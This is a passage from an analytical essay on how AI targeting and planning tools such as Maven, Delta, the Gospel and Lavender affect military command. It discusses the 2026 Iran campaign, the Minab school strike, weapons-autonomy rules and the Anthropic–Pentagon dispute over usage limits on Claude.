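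Maven's rapid adoption suggests that commanders find it useful, although some were also ordered to use it. Its spread makes the benefit harder to measure, because soon no American headquarters will be left without it for comparison.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, the combatant command for the Middle East, ran the American campaign and used Maven to help choose targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the first and last totals in the table. The others come from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as quoted in Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander* and *CENTCOM Chief*, and from a government figure that Democracy Now! reported.

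| Day of the war | Targets struck by American forces so far | Average per day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 February) | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 (3 March) | Nearly 2,000 | 330 |
| 12 (11 March) | Over 5,500 | 440 |
| 32 (31 March) | 11,000 | 275 |
| 38 (6 April) | Over 13,000 | 330 |

O'Connor (2026) says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign reached 13,000 after one month, but 38 days fits the other figures better.

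Cooper said that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days into seconds. A Central Command spokesman said in Manson (2026), *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI screened data first and human analysts then verified it. But the number of strikes is weak evidence for either claim. The first day was the busiest, and planners had prepared for it in advance. The rate later fell to a few hundred a day. The older planning process could also have handled that rate, since it "routinely manages hundreds of targets per cycle", according to CSET's study. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft carried out nearly 1,000 strikes a day, though several often hit the same target.

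Faster processing probably helped more against Iran's mobile missile launchers, which could drive away, but nobody has published how many the Americans destroyed because of it. The most persuasive claim came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, who said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who gets such a warning can turn away without asking anyone, so here automation gives more information to the person at the lowest level. Conley also said that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck 2026), but he was judging his own force's equipment, and no count has been published.

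Lacey expected AI's speed to be decisive in the opening engagements of a war. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, yet O'Connor reports that nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. People were still approving targets, and Lacey could point to that in reply, but it probably isn't what prevented victory, because American forces had already struck thousands of targets and Iran did not give in.

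### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but officials involved in it spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

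The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by about 2017. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that targeting officials had used images about seven years old. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

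Staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. According to officials, some people at Central Command relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people for the strike. They said thousands of analysts had built the target lists over decades, and that reviewers would normally have rechecked each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images, but it is not clear whether anyone did.

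The wrong entry predated the rush to war, so the speed of planning did not cause it. Speed and misplaced trust made it less likely that someone would catch the mistake at the end. Cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian deaths probably did too. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. If a review takes an hour, ten people working ten-hour days can check 1,000 targets in ten days, while one person would need 100 days. The officials were not sure that such a review would have saved the school.

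The remedy may be more automation, applied to a different task, as it was for the altitude displays on the *Vincennes*. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60 per cent. Better image recognition in the search for new targets would not have helped, because the planners already had this building's coordinates but were wrong about what it was.

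Central Command prepared and conducted the strike, which places the decision at theatre level, though public accounts do not name the officer who approved it. More generally, current and former security staff told Allam (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026) that the Trump administration had lowered the level at which officers could authorise lethal force. Maven was spreading at the same time, so the software is not necessarily the cause of a change in who approved strikes.

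Studies of civilian harm also have difficulty separating the effects of AI from those of other changes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when American forces began using AI for targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

### The 72-hour air plan

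Maven's early success was in planning artillery and missile fire. Planning air strikes is harder, because each one may need a particular weapon, a qualified pilot, a tanker aircraft, an escort and radio frequencies. American doctrine allows 72 hours for this, a timeline dating from the Vietnam War. One of CSET's two researchers saw that timeline repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study describes what a system like Maven could do at each stage of the planning cycle, although nobody has yet built one for the whole cycle.

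| Hours before the day of flying | Work | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | Outside the study |
| 60–36 | Develop and rank targets | Keep one current list in place of many spreadsheets and slides |
| 48–18 | Choose weapons, then assign and schedule aircraft | Collect the data for choosing weapons; draft the schedule in minutes |
| 18–12 | Write and send the orders | Produce the documents for a person to approve |
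| 12–0 | Units have the order and prepare to fly | Outside the study |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that software could speed up steps that take a total of 60 hours in the 72-hour cycle. These steps overlap and span only 48 hours, so even instant software would leave a 24-hour cycle. The researchers expect drafting and reviewing the schedule to take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18.

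Software may help more with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, because moving one aircraft to a new target can mean moving its tanker and escort too, which affects other missions. Parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS already use programs that rework thousands of deliveries when something changes. The calculations are comparable, but military planners must also account for an enemy trying to shoot down the aircraft.

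The researchers' account suggests how such a system could either concentrate or disperse planning, though they do not argue that it would do either. At present, squadrons promise the air operations centre a set number of flights with standard weapons and do much of the detailed planning themselves. If a target needs an unusual missile, the centre has to ask the squadron whether its available pilots are qualified to use it. If every pilot's qualifications were in a shared database, the centre could choose the pilots without asking, and so plan in more detail for more squadrons.

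The researchers also want commanders and units outside the centre to have the shared data. With data on the available weapons, crews and fuel, a smaller headquarters could use the same program to plan its own raid. This would be especially valuable if an enemy destroyed the main centre. But two headquarters might assign the same tanker to different raids, so someone would have to divide the tankers between them beforehand or keep control of the final schedule. The researchers expect "changes in decision authorities" but do not say whether authority would move towards the centre or away from it.

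Its main finding is that the largest obstacle is access to data. Programs of this kind exist, but the armed forces keep much of the data the programs need in individual units' spreadsheets. A Pentagon review identified the problem 20 years ago. Since then the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their units, but have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, drivers or pilots' qualifications. Preparing the data was also the slow part at Leningrad's computer centre in the 1960s.

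Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the obstacle as mostly bureaucratic. Units fear that others will misread their data or find mistakes in it. Units may also want to keep their influence, a reason the study does not mention. A squadron that has to be consulted about its pilots has some say in how the centre uses them, and may lose it by handing over the data.

The study also lists several risks:

- Officers may think less critically when software does more of the work, and may accept its output too readily.
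- Leaders may allow too little time and too few people for difficult judgements, which would also leave a headquarters in trouble if the software failed.
- Staff may stop cross-checking information because they believe the system has done it.
- The data may be incomplete, out of date or tampered with.
- The AI may be wrong while reporting high confidence.

The third risk closely matches what officials said about Minab two months after CSET published the study. The list draws on general research and known failures, so it does not show how often these risks occur in a headquarters.

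### Delta and Ukraine's artillery apps

Ukraine's Delta began as a volunteer project and became an official military system in 2023. It gives soldiers a shared digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people. It also carries live drone video and messages, and helps units plan drone flights. Software searches some of the video for Russian equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry has said this software recognises about 70 per cent of the equipment, taking 2.2 seconds per item. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The two figures may describe different tasks, and the higher one comes from the organisation that runs the software.

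Artillery units use other apps, including Kropyva, which runs on a tablet and calculates how a crew should aim its gun. GIS Arta takes a target's coordinates from a drone or scout, finds weapons within range and helps a commander assign the target to one of them. People approve the shot, often at a battery, battalion or brigade.

Press reports in 2022 said that GIS Arta had cut the time between finding a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one. These reports are the best-known evidence that software has made local action faster in Ukraine, but they rely largely on what developers and users told reporters. Russian artillery also became several times faster when it worked with drones, which suggests that much of the gain comes from connecting drones to guns. GIS Arta saves a few more minutes and makes it easier to use a neighbouring unit's guns.

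The same video lets senior officers direct very small units. Reporters and analysts who visited Ukrainian command posts have described battalion and brigade commanders watching assaults on screens and telling individual squads by radio where to go. Officers in Vietnam resented commanders who directed small units from helicopters. In Ukraine there is often a better reason to do it, because drone video can show who is round the next corner of a trench when the soldiers in it cannot see. Garicano's theory would then favour having the commander decide where the squad goes, for as long as the drone and the radio work.

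Detailed control from above is harder to justify when the higher headquarters knows no more than the battalion. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in Ukraine's 47th Mechanised Brigade, publicly asked to leave his post because of what he called stupid orders from above. He blamed the generals rather than their software. Ukraine's army also inherited a Soviet habit of giving detailed orders, so such disputes would probably occur without Delta. As with the American "tactical generals", nobody has published a count of such cases.

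Ukraine's government also influences drone crews without giving them orders. Units submit video of their hits through Delta and receive points, which they can spend on more drones. The government sets the points for each type of target and can raise them for those it most wants destroyed. Crews still choose what to attack and can use their local knowledge, but the points encourage them to follow the government's priorities. A crew might therefore pass up a low-scoring target that is about to kill nearby soldiers.

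### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used at least two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. According to Israeli officers, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The Gospel is known to exist because the Israeli military has described it in public. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day once it was running in the 2021 war. These figures don't measure the quality of the targets. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that an officer had to sign off on the system's recommendations, but that some units had lowered the amount of human intelligence they required to confirm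 one.

Much less is certain about Lavender. The main account, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine *+972*, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90 per cent accurate, officers received permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. If the sample was representative and the system marked 37,000 people, it misidentified roughly 3,700 of them.

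The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was one of the six. Officers said the check was mostly to make sure that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. The number of names did not force them to review so quickly. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could go through all 37,000 in about a day at 20 seconds each, or in a month at ten minutes each. They could also have checked who someone was long before an aircraft was ready to attack.

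The military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. Both descriptions could be partly true, since officers under pressure can treat a required check as a formality. Outsiders cannot tell how common this was without the records of individual strikes.

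The evidence about which ranks could approve strikes comes mainly from a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024. It reported that an Israeli order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, and risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. In previous conflicts, officers had rarely been allowed to risk ten or more. Senior commanders approved some strikes that endangered over 100 civilians. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the 7 October attack but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

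The high command therefore delegated many decisions to mid-ranking officers, within limits it set, while a central intelligence organisation used software to help supply the names. If both reports' dates are right, the high command delegated these decisions about two weeks before officers received permission to rely on Lavender's lists, so the permission cannot have caused the delegation.

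## What doctrine, officers and governments say

The *New York Times* reported that the Israeli order of October 2023 set which officers could approve a strike and how many civilian lives they could risk. Armed forces seldom publish anything so exact. Their doctrine and policies are good evidence of what leaders want, or want others to believe, but officers under pressure often act differently.

### Mission command in Western doctrine

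NATO's 2022 doctrine makes mission command the alliance's overarching command philosophy. Hepworth and colleagues note that the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces all profess it too, but they also quote a 2025 study by Sjøgren and Nilsson that found considerable differences in how Western forces practise it.

American practice has often departed from the doctrine of mission command. Washington intervened minute by minute in the *Mayaguez* rescue, and generals later used drone video to direct individual strikes. A theatre headquarters ran the 2026 campaign against Iran, but that is weaker evidence of a departure, because strikes on fixed buildings chosen well in advance leave subordinates little to decide. A better test of whether an army believes in mission command is how superiors act when something unexpected happens and all communications links are working.

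### Which principles a machine can meet

Western forces wrote these doctrines for people. Hepworth and colleagues list the principles of mission command and rate whether a machine could meet each one, and for several of them their answer is "Yes and No". They define the principles through Australian doctrine:

- Mutual trust depends on competence at the assigned task and runs both ways between commander and subordinate.
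- Shared understanding means that everyone knows what problem the force is trying to solve.
- The commander's intent gives the purpose, method and end state of an operation.
- Mission-style orders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how.
- Disciplined initiative is a duty to act when the situation calls for it.
- Risk acceptance means that commanders decide how much risk subordinates may take.

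The mixed answer is reasonable. A commander can come to trust planning software at a task where it has a good record, much as a colonel comes to trust a new captain, but the software does not need to trust its commander. Language models can handle orders fairly easily, but initiative is much harder. A captain who finds the enemy at a different bridge has a duty to depart from the plan and will answer for the result. A machine with the same freedom may depart from its orders in ways nobody foresaw, and nobody can hold it accountable. Without that freedom, it can only follow detailed orders.

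Hepworth and colleagues argue that the answer depends on context, including the machine's role and what the people around it are doing. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". In their view, the older standard assumes simple machines that people manage closely. Under meaningful human command, a commander would set the intent and the limits, and more capable machines would work within them.

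Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional operation and report no trial of it. Its main weakness, which Hinote's pre-trained algorithms share, is that a single theatre headquarters could write the intent for every machine in the force. Hepworth and colleagues also expect the growing supply of data to push armed forces towards decentralisation. The evidence from manufacturers only partly supports this, because better communications pushed those firms towards centralisation.

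### Chinese writings

Chinese military writers describe AI as a chief of staff, which would assess the situation and prepare plans for a commander who still decides. A 2025 article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, instead argued that people should do the planning and AI should carry it out, supporting human commanders without replacing them. Both approaches leave the decision with a person but do not specify how senior that person should be.

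Software that acts as a chief of staff could serve a battalion as easily as an army group, and Kevin Pollpeter told Breaking Defense that many Chinese writers on military information technology favour giving more authority to lower levels of command. The structure of the Chinese military makes this difficult. Each larger unit has a political commissar alongside its commander, and a Communist Party committee makes the major decisions collectively. Suppose an order takes an hour to prepare, with half the time spent on staff work and half in committee. Software that did the staff work ten times faster would still leave a total of 33 minutes. Chinese rules allow a commander to decide alone in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards, so the delay matters most for important decisions that are not quite urgent enough to count as emergencies.

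The leadership also doubts its officers. Since about 2015 official publications have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. An army could respond either by giving weak officers software that helps them decide, or by using the software to send better information to senior officers and keep decisions with them.

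Recent events suggest the Chinese leadership would be reluctant to delegate anything with political consequences. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. The *PLA Daily* accused them of trampling on the system that gives Xi Jinping the final say in military affairs. However, a purge of generals is only indirect evidence of how much authority battalions would be given. The Soviet Union was at least as concerned with political control and still accepted that its air-defence units might have to fight alone.

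Western analysts know much less about Chinese military conduct than about American conduct. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so analysts rely on publications in which Chinese officers argue for what the armed forces should do. Some of those officers describe American ideas, and their enthusiasm for decentralisation may not reflect Chinese plans.

### Seventeen Australian officers

Doctrine also provides little evidence of whether officers would use the machines. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose interviewees from joint, Army, divisional, brigade and unit headquarters because earlier studies had found cultural differences between officers with long staff experience and those who served with regiments. They limited the study to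 the period up to 2030.

Neads and colleagues theorise that an army's shared beliefs affect both what it expects to gain from a technology and how hard it finds the change. In 1940 the French army had tanks that were in many respects better than Germany's. But its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, so they dismissed armoured manoeuvre and prepared to defend. By the same reasoning, an army that doubts its captains may buy software that could help captains make decisions, then give it only to colonels. Younger officers will not necessarily press for change either. Neads and colleagues cite American research which found that junior officers were too busy learning their trade to take much interest in innovation.

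The Australian officers mostly agreed on why the Army wanted automation. They tended to see China as a destabilising influence, and several worried about the range, precision and speed of modern weapons. An army that wants the technology could still use it in different ways, so the study concentrates on networks and trust.

Neads and colleagues treat a command network as a product of tactics, procurement and military culture as well as technology. Changing one of these affects the others, often in ways that are hard to predict. For example, an army might centralise command unintentionally by buying planning software to help its brigades. If the software needs current fuel and ammunition figures from every company, battalions will spend more time reporting, and the brigade will have enough detail to start correcting the battalions.

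According to the study, what soldiers trust machines to do will limit the machines' use as much as what the machines can do. The study also considers soldiers' trust in the doctrine for using the machines. Mission command already requires superiors to accept that a subordinate may choose differently than they would. If the subordinate used software to help make the choice, the superior has to trust the subordinate, the software and the subordinate's ability to tell when the software is wrong. Training together can build trust in the subordinate, but it helps with the other two only if the exercises include software that makes mistakes.

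Eighteen interviews can show the range of views in an army but not how common each is. Even in a random sample, an opinion held by three of the 17 officers could be shared by anywhere from about 4 to 43 per cent of the officer corps. The interviews also took place before language models could draft a staff estimate, so officers' expectations may have changed a great deal since.

### Surveys at the American war colleges

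Paul Lushenko, a U.S. Army officer, described a survey experiment he had run in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. He surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the most senior posts. He varied whether an AI system was used for tactical or strategic decisions, and whether a person or a machine supervised it. Officers' support for a system did not always match their trust in it.

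That gap matters for how armed forces interpret enthusiasm. A colonel might back a new system because China is building one, but decline to rely on it in battle. Or the colonel might use it without trusting it, because everyone else is using it. A survey cannot show which is more likely, because respondents risk nothing when they answer questions about an imaginary system.

Lushenko's design resembles the grid of automation and centralisation, but his second variable is the level of the decision rather than the rank of the person who makes it. A general can make a tactical decision, as American commanders did when they chose bombs from their headquarters, so officers' preference for AI at the tactical level does not show that they want junior officers to decide. A survey could test this directly by describing one strike and varying only the rank of the person who approves it.

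### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, and those who use the weapons must follow the law of war.

The US requirement for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every case. A person can exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

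The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if an operator supervises them. Patriot's automatic mode falls roughly into this group, so the directive exempts from this review the kind of automation that contributed to the American friendly-fire accidents of 2003.

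It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it governs a missile that chooses its own target but probably not Maven. Stricter rules for autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab, because people had approved the target.

This version of the directive may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to his memorandum as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a quick revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, no new version had appeared by the end of that month.

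Some reasons to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons have nothing to do with weakening safeguards. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things, and recommends tighter definitions. The Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to put the directive's requirement for human judgement into law. Its draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Passing the requirement into law would matter even if the wording stayed the same, because the defence secretary could no longer change it without Congress.

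### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that was mostly about speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises it as a plan to build an "AI-first" force around seven projects, with wider access to data and more computing power. One of the projects covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike (Department of War, 2026). The department also wants new commercial models soon after release, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes as a 30-day "model parity" requirement.

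Thirty days is a short time for a staff to learn how a new model fails. Officers who have spent months finding out that one version fails to account for cloud cover may have to start again with the next, which has other faults. A headquarters could reduce this problem by running the old and new versions together on the same exercise, but that also takes time.

Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Its effect depends on what the law prohibits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. The requirement for human judgement comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, which the department was told to rewrite five months later. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore relies on Pentagon policy to keep people involved, and has no say if that policy changes.

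### Promises in Paris and Geneva

France and other countries adopted a declaration on AI-enabled weapons at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They promised to keep people responsible and accountable for the use of force, and not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" makes the second promise narrow. A weapon that a commander switches on, limits to one area for an hour and can switch off is not completely outside human control, even if it chooses every target.

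A draft discussed at United Nations talks in Geneva required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. American and Russian diplomats had this requirement removed on the last day of the session, 4 September 2026, along with wording on predictable and reliable operation, according to the *Washington Post* report that RTVI summarises. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* gives the same account. The text was only advisory, but the deletions show that both governments wanted to avoid making these commitments.

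### A person, but of what rank?

These rules say much more about whether a person is involved than about which person.

| Rule | What it asks of people | Rank it sets for approving an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate judgement over the use of force | None, though senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before use |
| January 2026 memorandum | Use of AI within the law | None |
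| Paris declaration (2025) | Responsibility, and some human control within a chain of command | None |
| Senate committee's draft (2026) | Appropriate judgement and ultimate responsibility | None beyond "commanders and operators" |

An army could follow all four whether a corporal or the defence secretary approved each shot. Rules of engagement and orders that delegate authority set the required rank. One such order required Donald Rumsfeld's approval for American strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Governments usually keep these documents secret, partly with good reason, since an enemy who knew of that threshold could delay an attack by making sure that 31 civilians were nearby.

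A single published rank would suit some targets much better than others. Outsiders can't tell from the public rules whether a force is becoming more centralised.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because both the need for a human decision and the rank of the person who makes it are public. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in the United States that decision belongs to the president.

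### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute over military AI in 2026 was also about whether a person decides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

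The Pentagon mainly argues that authority over how the country fights belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them, because they answer for it and a company's executives do not. Common Dreams quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had not raised such objections. The Pentagon also says it did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, so in its view the law and its own policies were enough.

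In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepts that the military makes military decisions, but says that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no person in the loop. He thinks such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says that Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance is more a matter of principle. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life on a scale that existing law did not anticipate.

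Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that officers should run operations, but disagree about whether a limit on a whole category of use interferes with that. Anthropic says its exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for certain manoeuvres. The Pentagon can answer that the boundaries of these categories are unclear, and that a crew facing a hundred drones has no time to consider whether its defences have become "fully autonomous".

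According to the court record, Anthropic's limits were only contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. It could have objected afterwards, but it could not have stopped a shot from being fired. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The Pentagon's worry is more justified for the next model. A force that wants every new version within 30 days depends on its supplier to keep providing them, and a supplier in a dispute with it could refuse. Buying from several companies would reduce that risk without forcing any of them to accept the same terms.

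The limits would also have left most current military uses unaffected. They allowed software to propose targets for people to approve, as in the campaign against Iran, and did not specify what rank the approver must hold.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on Claude, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential.

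The government's conduct did not fit its stated fears well. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while similar restrictions were in force. It kept negotiating after announcing the ban. In March it was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. A six-month phase-out explains some of that use, since removing software from a headquarters during a war is itself risky.

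Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, had made a similar argument after an earlier ruling. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

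On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

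That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in the California court's record.
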